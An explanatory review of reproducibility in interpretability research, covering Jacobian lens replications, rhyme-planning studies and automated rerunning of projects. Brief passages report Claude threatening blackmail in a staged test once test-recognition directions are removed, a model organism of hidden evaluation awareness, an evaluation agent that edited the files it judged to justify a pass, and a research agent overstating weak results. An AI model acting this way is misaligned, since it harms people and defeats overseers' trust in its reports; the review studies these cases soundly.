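Nanda writes that the core claims replicated. The table supports this for reading concepts, but much less for multi-step reasoning. If a model finds the capital of the country that makes champagne by first identifying France, then swapping "France" in the middle layers should change the answer more than swapping "Paris" does. This happened in Claude, but in Qwen, swapping the answer had more effect throughout. That leaves open a simpler explanation, that the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so editing one partly edits the other.

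Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy and attributes the rhyme and arithmetic failures to experimenter error or a less capable model. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them, and one could give the same explanations even if the finding were specific to Claude.

Nanda expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour but poor at confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and produce many false positives. In one of the paper's experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", and Claude sometimes threatened blackmail in a staged scenario where it normally never does. They take this as a sign that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out that the edit may also have stopped the model from writing those words, which would change how the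 text continued.

The replication needed little computing power. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass (the computation that produces derivatives) for each entry of the activation on each prompt. According to Nanda, the paper's tests show that 10 prompts are almost as good as 1,000. As an experiment, the team used four prompts to fit a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 graphics chips. A coding agent implemented the method well from the paper alone, though Nanda strongly recommends running the paper's evaluations on such a lens and reading some of the results.

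### A reimplementation on a laptop

*JLence* reproduces the Jacobian lens on an Apple laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Its author wrote the program from the description in a post by Nikolenko, which had no public code. This makes it a more independent check than rerunning Anthropic's program.

Four tests of the code came before any experiment.

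| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Decoding the final activation gives the model's own logits | No difference |
| Setting $J = I$ gives the logit lens | No difference |
| The matrix for the last layer has $2/(S+1)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere | Exact |
| The derivatives match those from small nudges to the activation | Within 0.5 to 2.1 per cent |

The third check relies on counting pairs of positions. A prompt of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of a position with itself or a later one. At the last layer no computation remains, so an activation affects only itself. The $S$ pairs of a position with itself each contribute an identity matrix, and the rest contribute zero. With three tokens, three of the six pairs contribute an identity matrix, so the diagonal of the average is ½. A program that averages over the wrong pairs would give a different number.

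For the fourth check, the program moves the activation a small step in each direction, reruns the model, and divides the change in output by the distance moved. On Gemma 2 9B, rounding made smaller steps less accurate, though without it they should be more accurate. The error was 0.5 per cent with a step of 0.1, 7 per cent with 0.01 and 33 per cent with 0.001. Someone who ran only the smallest step could have mistaken the rounding error for a bug.

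The second check replaces the fitted matrix, so it can't detect an error in it. Comparing a finished lens with one from Anthropic's code tests the matrix too. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, reports that its own version matched the reference code to within $10^{-8}$ on the same model. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, reports cosine similarities of 0.66 to 0.98 with Neuronpedia's lens for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, depending on the layer. The lower figure could come from different fitting texts or from a mistake, and fitting both lenses on the same texts would show which.

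The laptop experiments gave the J-lens a clear advantage on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands:

| Model | J-lens rank of "Paris" | Logit lens finds "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 to 4 by layers 7–13 | Around layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 to 61 by layers 8–10 | Around layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 89 by layers 7–8 | Around layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top of the list by layer 25 | Layer 31 |

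Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, as in Claude. The control, a question about Germany that the same edit should not affect, was less reliable. Qwen 7B's answer did not change, but Gemma 2 9B gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.58 before the edit and "Beijing" 0.72 after it. The edit had apparently replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France".

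According to the *JLence* readme, five of six findings reproduce. This count overstates the result, because one of the five is the set of code checks and another consists of anecdotes about what models "want" or "fear". The sixth finding, which did not reproduce, is that removing the workspace harms reasoning and spares routine abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, removing J-lens directions cut scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, but removing random directions cut them by 31.8 per cent. This could be because selectivity appears only in much larger models, as the author suggests, or because Gurnee and colleagues choose the directions to remove by a different procedure, which the author also notes.

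### The reported failure on GPT-2

In a post on the forum LessWrong, a self-described beginner who tested the J-lens concluded that it doesn't work on GPT-2 small or medium. The tester is neither an AI researcher nor a developer, and used AI to write all of the code. PyTorch no longer supports the tester's Intel Mac, so the tester used a port of the method, with Anthropic's repository as a reference.

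The port passed two checks. Setting $J$ to the identity gave exactly the logit lens, and the derivatives matched the measured effects of small nudges to within $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. A mistake in the derivatives is therefore unlikely. As with the laptop version, neither check tests whether the fitting texts and positions were well chosen.

The main experiment used 60 prompts that were not used in fitting. For each one, the tester took the word that GPT-2 itself ranked first and looked up its rank in both lenses at every layer before the last. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 of these layers. (The two lenses are identical at the twelfth.) The logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43, while the J-lens had median ranks in the thousands at early layers and reached 5 to 38 only in the last two.

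On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers. The post lists the remaining layer as a win for the J-lens, but it gives the ranks there as 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, and lower ranks are better. Either the two numbers are swapped or the J-lens did worse at that layer too.

The first lens was fitted on 30 sequences of text, compared with about 1,000 in the paper. Refitting it on 150 hardly changed the result. About 100 sequences are enough for a usable lens, according to Anthropic's instructions, so too little text is not a good explanation for the result.

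The choice of positions mattered much more. When the tester left out the first 16 tokens of each sequence, the average of the median ranks at early layers fell from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 lowered it to 408. That is still much worse than the logit lens, but going from 16 to 32 cut the rank almost fivefold, so the tester may have stopped before reaching the best setting.

Another forum user, phoenix, had suggested that word frequency explains part of what the J-lens shows. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned bias $\beta$, so the scores contain a term, $W_U\beta$, that is the same for every activation. The tester found a correlation of 0.656 between this term and log word frequency, close to phoenix's 0.67. A lens that extracts nothing useful will therefore still rank common words highly, and these are often the right answer.

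Subtracting the term worsened the results for both lenses. At the first layer, the right word's rank fell from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens, which still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so noise alone would put the right word near rank 25,000 on average. The J-lens's much lower ranking suggests that something in the fitted matrix was pushing the right word down.

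The same confound produced a false success. When the tester kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But it ranked only nine different tokens first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The tester caught this by reading the output and published it as a warning to other beginners.

A separate test makes a coding error less likely as the cause. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method's running costs, also found that the plain J-lens, in a version that left out the first 16 positions, predicts the next word worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 medium. The engineer traced the problem to a few directions that the matrix amplifies about ten times as much as the rest, which gives grammar and punctuation too much weight.

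The engineer's remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

$(J + \lambda I)h = Jh + \lambda h$

As $\lambda$ grows, the mixture turns into the logit lens, which explains why scores recover towards the logit lens's level. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294, while the logit lens alone scored 0.275. The difference is small and comes from one model, and some of the engineer's samples had only 32 items.

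On GPT-2, the J-lens is probably worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next word, but the logit lens was designed for that task. In the laptop tests, the logit lens also matched or beat the J-lens at agreeing with the model's next word in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens did better, agreeing 10.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 per cent for the logit lens.

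The logit lens also has an advantage on GPT-2. The beginner's post quotes Belrose and colleagues as saying that it works reasonably well on that model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites their finding that it fails completely on some other models of the same generation, including BLOOM and OPT. Running the beginner's code on a small OPT model would take little compute and would show how much the choice of GPT-2 affected the result.

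This defence doesn't cover the tester's measurement of how well each lens predicted the next five words of the text from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. That task is closer to the J-lens's stated purpose, and layer 9 is well past the noisy early layers. The J-lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it gave the actual words probabilities thousands of times lower. On the medium model the gap was 5 to 7 nats, smaller than on the small model at every distance. The post nevertheless describes the gap as widening with scale, because on the medium model it grows with distance.

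The post doesn't test the J-lens on questions with a hidden intermediate such as "spider", where it is supposed to help most. GPT-2 small may be too weak to answer such questions at all. The results are a good reason not to replace the logit lens with the J-lens in work on GPT-2, but they provide little evidence about how the J-lens performs on Claude or Qwen 27B.

### Tests from later in 2026

Editing experiments support the idea that the two lenses suit different jobs. In *MicroLens* (2026), researchers tried to push a model towards a chosen answer by adding a word's direction at the last token. On 79 questions about capitals, the logit lens direction worked at least 90 per cent of the time from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens direction did not reach that rate until layer 28. J-lens directions were significantly better for swapping one fact for another. Logit lens swaps succeeded on only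 2 per cent of items in one comparison and 16 per cent in another.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers a reason. On several open models, J-lens directions were more persistent than random ones across layers, tokens and contexts. Averaging over all later positions favours lasting information over the short-lived information that the choice of the next word often depends on.

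The gain over the logit lens can be modest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for answers that Minerva 7B, an open model, represents internally but doesn't give. Between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth, the J-lens found 25 such answers and the logit lens found 21. The study describes this as "absolute dominance", which is too strong a term for a difference of four prompts.

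Two tests of the lens as a detector fit Nanda's expectation that it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to emit a marker connected with recognising a test, and tests whether the lens can predict the marker at the start of the reply. The measure is the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Anthropic's readout reached a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks, and an extended word list reached 0.717, so the result depended on which words were looked for. A forum user also tried Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5 7B on a model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a simple word-counting method, and the difference fell short of the margin the user had set in advance.

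*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a counterexample to the workspace claim. Researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B a value in an arithmetic task and studied whether the model adopted it. They split the activations into parts inside and outside the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues had, and swapped each part between runs that adopted the value and runs that did not. Swapping the outside part reduced adoption to zero, whereas a random change of the same size left it at 35 per cent. In Claude, the outside part had contributed almost nothing to what the model reported. Both results can be right, because Llama 8B is a much smaller model and deciding whether to trust a number is a different task from naming a sport. But given these results, researchers cannot assume that the lens will show everything that matters to a decision.

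Some outside work improves the method. *R-Lens* changes how the program computes derivatives, for instance by treating the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, so that errors build up less on the way back to the early layers. In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the modified lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the original shows it at layer 14. The tests check whether unstated intermediate words like this appear in the lens's top ten. The smallest models gained nothing from the change, and the largest, a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters, gained most. On nearly every model, removing the modified lens's directions also harmed answers more than removing the original's. The noise in early layers therefore seems to come partly from the method, and not only from a lack of readable content in those layers.

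### Code that nobody maintains

None of these improvements can go into Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* repository, whose readme describes it as a reference implementation that is "not maintained and not accepting contributions". Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool for viewing attention heads, has the same notice and adds that the company doesn't commit to fixes. The Apache 2.0 licence for *jacobian-lens* lets anyone copy and change the code, and the repository includes the test prompts, though not the texts used to fit Claude's lenses. Outsiders got less with Garcon in 2021, when Anthropic released only a description of it.

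Other people have taken over the upkeep. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* announced ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and asked people to contribute more. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used its own fork of the code, and both the fork and the study's lenses are public. Festyve's files work with both its own program and Anthropic's, so users can at least exchange lenses between the two.

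Most users can skip the fitting step by using ready-made lenses. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face dated a week after the release, repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B with Anthropic's code and a Neuronpedia lens. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This confirms that the released code and lens work together, but an error in either would have affected the article's results too.

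With no maintained version to set a standard, the lenses in circulation differ in ways that their shared name hides:

| Lens | Fitting text | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude | 1,000 sequences | Final layer as the target |
| Nanda, Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 sequences | Next-to-last layer as the target; skips four tokens |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 3 4B | 616 sequences | Fitted on the base model |
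| *Silent Dissent*, Gemma | 100 sequences | Fitted on the instruction-tuned model |
| kameshkanna, Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 sequences | Estimates the matrix from 32 random projections |

The last of these, from a second project called *jspace-lenses*, replaces exact derivatives with estimates from random projections. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 entries per activation, so an exact fit needs 3,584 backward passes for each prompt. Random projections need far fewer, but they add noise that has to average out over the prompts.

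*Silent Dissent* refitted the lens for Gemma because Neuronpedia's was fitted to the base model and the paper studied the chat version. It kept the base-model lens as a second reading to check whether a finding depends on the fit. A similar comparison would have been more useful on GPT-2, where skipping 32 tokens improved the early-layer ranks twentyfold, than another hundred sequences of text.

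## What open tools have made reproducible

When researchers say that an interpretability result reproduces, as several testers of the Jacobian lens did, they can mean that the released code runs on someone else's machine, that a rerun or a new program gives the published numbers, or that the explanation also holds for models the original study didn't test. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A script can run without errors and still give a different number from the paper's, and a result reproduced on GPT-2 small may not hold for Llama.

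### Competition of Mechanisms

In 2025, five researchers at the University of Amsterdam tried all three on a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues, which studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that copies from the prompt will continue with "Google", and one that recalls the fact will continue with "Apple". Ortu and colleagues traced the outcome to a few attention heads and released their code.

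Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found the original code scattered over several branches (parallel versions of a repository), and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. The team merged the branches, fixed errors that had caused mismatched results, and rewrote the plotting scripts in another language. The computing was modest by comparison, taking 57 hours on one graphics chip for the final results and another 40.5 for tests and failed runs.

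The released data had a fault that would not have triggered an error message. According to the original paper, the model completes every prompt in the set correctly when nothing contradicts the fact. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia 6.9B for 9,137. They filtered the prompts again and continued with 6,098 for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

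The main results held on the corrected data. Attention blocks in GPT-2 small favoured the copied word by up to about 1.3 logits, and feed-forward blocks by at most 0.7. Two attention heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, work against copying. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent, close to the original rise from 4 to 50 per cent. Both papers call this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads. The same heads also work against the correct name in the John and Mary task, so their role extends beyond this kind of prompt.

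The explanation held up less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured copying, or boosting the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either Llama uses more heads for this, or the logit lens, which the team used to find the heads, missed the important ones.

Even within GPT-2 small, the result depended on the prompts' subject matter and wording. More than half of the original prompts concern cars or computers, and product names such as "Nintendo DS Lite" often contain the answer. Boosting the two heads made true answers more common than copied ones in those categories and in one for internet and telecoms, but copied answers remained more common in all the others. When the team turned the second half of the prompt into a question, the share of true answers rose to almost 50 per cent without any change to the heads,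 though on a smaller, separately filtered set of prompts.

### Rerunning thirty projects

Repairing one repository took a team of five. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) automated much of the checking in *The Story is Not the Science* with MechEvalAgent, which is built on the coding agent Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and answers a yes-or-no checklist. A fresh session then tries to repeat the work without access to the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

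Bai and colleagues applied it to thirty mechanistic interpretability projects. An AI research agent had produced twenty of them. In ten of these, the agent had to replicate known findings, including the John and Mary circuit, and in the other ten it worked on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were repositories that people had written for published research. Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for variety, so the failure rates describe only these thirty projects, not the whole field.

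| Problem | Share of the 30 projects |
|---|---|
| At least one failed reproducibility check | Over 90% |
| At least one failed coherence check | 80% |
| No adequate measure of uncertainty for the main results | 80% |
| Code departs from the plan | 23.3% |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3% |
| Effect too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% |

The top figure sounds worse than it is. The checks on code quality, which failed 60 per cent of the time on average, cover redundant code as well as crashes, and many of the crashes were ones that the research agent had fixed a few lines later. The scoring is also strict. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any of the three runs found one. About ten checks bear on reproducibility. If each run wrongly failed each check 2 per cent of the time, independently, the share of faultless projects with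 at least one recorded failure would be

$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$

The finding about missing error bars is more reliable, because the overall failure rate stayed at 80 per cent when two of the three runs had to agree. All twenty AI-produced projects failed this check, compared with four of the ten human ones. The groups were much closer over the whole checklist, with the human repositories passing 78.9 per cent of the checks and the two AI groups passing 75.0 and 75.7 per cent.

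Some cases are more serious than redundant code. In a project on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first twenty examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In its attempt at the John and Mary circuit, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had isolated retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Among the human projects, one repository had no code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

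Three of the study's authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one author per project, and agreed with the system on more than 80 per cent of the answers. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures they found, and another 51 they missed. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45 per cent, so reading a repository is a poor substitute for running it. The system also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass.

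AI agents are getting better at rerunning experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) compares three systems on 16 recent interpretability papers, and systems lose points for silent shortcuts like the one in the acronym project. The Mechanist system scored 92.2 per cent for carrying out experiments as specified and 83.3 per cent for experimental design. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, scored roughly 9 to 13 per cent lower across the four areas the judges assessed.

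### Recovering published numbers with new code

A newly written program, such as the laptop version of the Jacobian lens, gives a more independent check than a rerun of the original code. Writing one takes much less work now that libraries handle model access. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that chains recording, patching, steering and evaluation into a single pipeline, and tests it on two published studies. The framework accesses models through nnterp and NNsight.

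One reproduced result is the circuit for the John and Mary task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* using Redwood's fork of the library that became TransformerLens. In the circuit's final step, three "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Two "negative" heads push the output away from that name. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by replacing its output at the last token with its output from an altered prompt. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Replacing the three name movers lowered this difference most, and replacing the two negative heads raised it most.

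The two teams accessed the model through different software, so a fault in one library's loading code is unlikely to explain those five heads. Wang and colleagues had also found heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but this part of the circuit was only partly reproduced. Disrupting the signal from these heads lowered the scores of two name movers by 28.9 and 22.8 per cent of the gap between the normal and altered prompts, but the remaining name mover's score rose by 4.9 per cent.

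The other study was *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues rebuilt it for LLaMA-2-13B as a difference of averages at layer 14, true minus false, and added it to false statements. If $p$ is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and the star marks the steered run, the effect is

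$\dfrac{p^{*}_{\text{false}} - p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}}$

For example, if $p$ averages −0.4 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.48, the effect is 0.88. Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained this value, compared with 0.85 in the original. When they subtracted the direction from true statements, they obtained 0.98, compared with 0.97 in the original.

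The accuracies of linear probes for truth matched less closely, differing by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 pairs of values. The team ran everything with fixed prompts and settings, so it isn't clear whether that difference is a real discrepancy or ordinary variation between runs.

### Why the name movers seem dispensable

In the Murano paper, Bayat Makou and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the heads that supposedly deliver the answer, by replacing their outputs with average ones. This should erase the particular name while keeping whatever is common to all the prompts. Surprisingly, the model did marginally better without these heads, with its score rising from 3.484 to 3.520.

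A component is necessary if the model fails without it, so this result can't show that the name movers are necessary. It also doesn't show that they do nothing, because other heads may replace them. Wang and colleagues had found "backup" name movers in GPT-2 small, which normally contribute little but start copying the name when the regular ones are disabled. For example, if the regular heads supply 3 points of a score of 3.5, and the backups supply 3 points once those heads are disabled, the total is still 3.5.

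The head-by-head test avoided this by holding every other attention head at its normal output, so no backup head could compensate. Both results can be correct, because the test measured what a head contributes in an ordinary run, while the removal measured whether the model can work without it.

The choice of average is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would preserve useful information, such as one name appearing twice. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't specify which sentences they used. If the backup explanation is right, the score should collapse when the removal is repeated with the backup heads held at their normal outputs.

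Agreement with a published circuit is also weak evidence if the published account is wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the components of six known circuits. Its explanations often matched the experts', but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of the circuits from its training data. Some of the experts' labels were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. Scoring against the published label would therefore penalise an agent that described this head more accurately.

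### Does a model plan its rhymes?

A researcher who claims that an explanation holds for another model has to decide what should match between the two models. Trott proposes five possibilities: the function a component performs, its position, when it develops in training, how it connects to other components, and its geometry in the weights or activations. Anthropic's work on poetry makes a claim about position that researchers outside Anthropic can test on any model that can write rhymes.

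In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

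Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, using six public cross-layer transcoders and one consumer graphics card. The study splits Anthropic's result into three claims:

- the intervention works at only one position in the text
- that position is the line break
- features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line

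In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tried, injecting a rhyme word had an effect at exactly one token, so the claim about a single position generalised. In a larger set of 444 pairs of prompts and words, 247 showed a detectable effect, always at the last token of the prompt. But these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the last token is where the model is about to produce the rhyme word anyway. Random features also had most of their effect there, though it was much smaller. The injected word became likely enough to alter the text in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

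Jacopin recovered neither of the other two claims. To test the line break under the most favorable conditions, Jacopin ended the prompt there and let the model write the whole line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, producing lines such as "Around the town, she went about." The rhyme, six words later, was still the one the model would have used without any injection. A search through all the active features found no more rhyme features at the line break than at ordinary words.

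These tests could still have missed a plan. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words, while Lindsey and colleagues had traced backwards from the model's finished line to whatever caused it. Jacopin explains that no tool can do such tracing for these transcoders on a consumer graphics card. circuit-tracer supports cross-layer transcoders for two of the four models, so someone with more GPU memory could try it on those.

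Activation patching does not require choosing features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where their rhymes differed. While Gemma 2 2B processed one poem, the program replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. This would also have transferred any plan for the rhyme stored there. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.12$). The model rhymed with its own poem in only about 30 per cent of lines, but even a transfer at that rate would have produced several hundred changes. The design could detect a rate of 1.4 per cent.

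Jacopin calls the outcome a boundary condition, meaning a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than any of these models, and planning may appear only above some size. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the models improvise, but reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove there is none.

### Larger open models

Jacopin ends by asking for the smallest model that shows the complete effect. Ma and Rui had already given a partial answer in *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), where they ran nearly the same patching test on 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

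| Study | Model | Intervention | Lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | Patch the line break in every layer | 67% |
| Ma and Rui | 13 others, 0.6B to 70B | Patch the line break in every layer | 0 to 7% |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Patch the line break in every layer | 0.9% (0.3% unpatched) |

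Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B showed no effect and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B showed a strong one. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found that control of the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. This evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, although a separate test with steering vectors gave the same result for the largest model of each family.

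Their probes could also decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in several models that did not use it there. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all of these models plan.

The Gemma family may be unusual. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and Rui found no effect in the larger Gemma 3 12B, which seems at odds with the Gemma 2 result. The studies used different generations of Gemma and different interventions, so running both methods on both Gemma models would be a useful next step.

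*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, sets a stricter standard for what counts as planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and also shape the text leading up to it. In a simple case, given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B has active features for "accountant" that help it choose "an" over "a". Switching those features off made "an" less likely.

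The Qwen3 models met only half of the standard on couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3 and a new rhyme's features by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, against a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the old words had. Jacopin cites the paper as reproducing rhyme planning, but its results meet only the weaker part of the definition.

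Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest how Qwen3 rhymes without planning ahead. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This fits Ma and Rui's finding in the same model family that patching the first line's last word redirected the rhyme, while patching the line break had almost no effect. The studies used different methods, and together they make a good case that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters retrieve their rhymes late in the second line.

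### Errors in the replications

Jacopin devotes an appendix to coding mistakes that raised no error. The most serious was a hook in the wrong place. A transcoder's encoder must read the same activation it was trained on, which for these transcoders is the input to the feed-forward block. Jacopin's earlier code instead read the residual stream after the block, and it reported three rhyme features active at the last token, with strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the hook in the right place, all three were exactly zero.

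*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin's earlier paper, used this code. It argues that small transformers commit to a rhyme early and never revise it. A second version includes a correction. The steering results still hold because steering uses only the decoder, the half of the transcoder that writes its output. For the same reason, successful steering did not reveal that the encoder was reading the wrong vector.

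A reconstruction test exposed the error. If the hook is right, the transcoder should roughly reproduce the block's real output. With the correct input, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output in layer 25, but with the wrong input it did worse than a prediction of all zeros. The test takes one run of the model, so anyone who loads someone else's transcoder could run it before using the transcoder.

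In another error, the program wrongly assumed that Qwen3's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before the word, so it skipped a token and measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself". A change in the surrounding software also moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, even though the weights were identical. Like the library bugs described earlier, both problems produced believable numbers. Printing the measured token would catch the first, and recording the exact software versions would at least explain the second.

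One check on patching was to swap the two poems' activations at a word in the middle of a line they share. These activations are identical, so the swap should change nothing. An early version of the program failed this check, which led Jacopin to a real defect.

### The obstacles that remain

Open code and models have removed cost and access as barriers to small and medium-sized studies. Jacopin needed one consumer graphics card, and readers can recompute the study's tables from the saved outputs without one. Released data also let readers make corrections that they could not make from the paper alone. Dotsinski and colleagues found a faulty filter only because Ortu and colleagues had published their prompts.

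Open tools don't help outsiders reproduce findings about the internals of a proprietary model. Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or the 30-million-feature transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained for it. Outsiders can test whether other models plan their rhymes, as Gemma 3 27B does, but these tests can support the finding about Haiku only by analogy and cannot refute it.

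Missing settings are a separate, avoidable obstacle. According to Jacopin, the Anthropic paper gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and its interactive figures have no table of values, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the settings. In Jacopin's tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the model and transcoder. In one combination, replacing a single injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. The resulting probability was still only 0.009, so a ratio reported without its baseline can mislead.

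Better reporting takes little effort. Hanna and Ameisen state both multipliers, say that they found them by manual search, and link to the code. A company that keeps its model private could still publish the strengths, the baselines and the numbers behind each figure. Outsiders would then know exactly which experiment to repeat on the models they have.

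## How community tools shaped other parts of machine learning

Errors in interpretability code can go unnoticed for years, possibly because the field has had few scores that everyone computes. If a software change halves a translation system's score, somebody will ask why, but an attribution chart has no such score. Researchers in other parts of machine learning also rely on shared code, volunteers' repairs and methods that began on forums, but most of them have had a common score. If this explanation is right, errors in their code should have surfaced quickly.

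### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated body that has to run, and its score is the total reward it collects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of the same algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), five times each with the same settings. The table gives the average score and its standard error on two tasks, running (HalfCheetah) and hopping (Hopper).

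| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code from 2015 | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

A new algorithm that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, would beat TRPO or lose to it depending on which implementation of TRPO it was compared with. No implementation was best at both running and hopping, since OpenAI's was the worst at running but slightly the best at hopping.

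Some of the variation is due to chance. When Henderson and colleagues ran one program ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$). But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the original code and OpenAI's on HalfCheetah, which is about six times its standard error.

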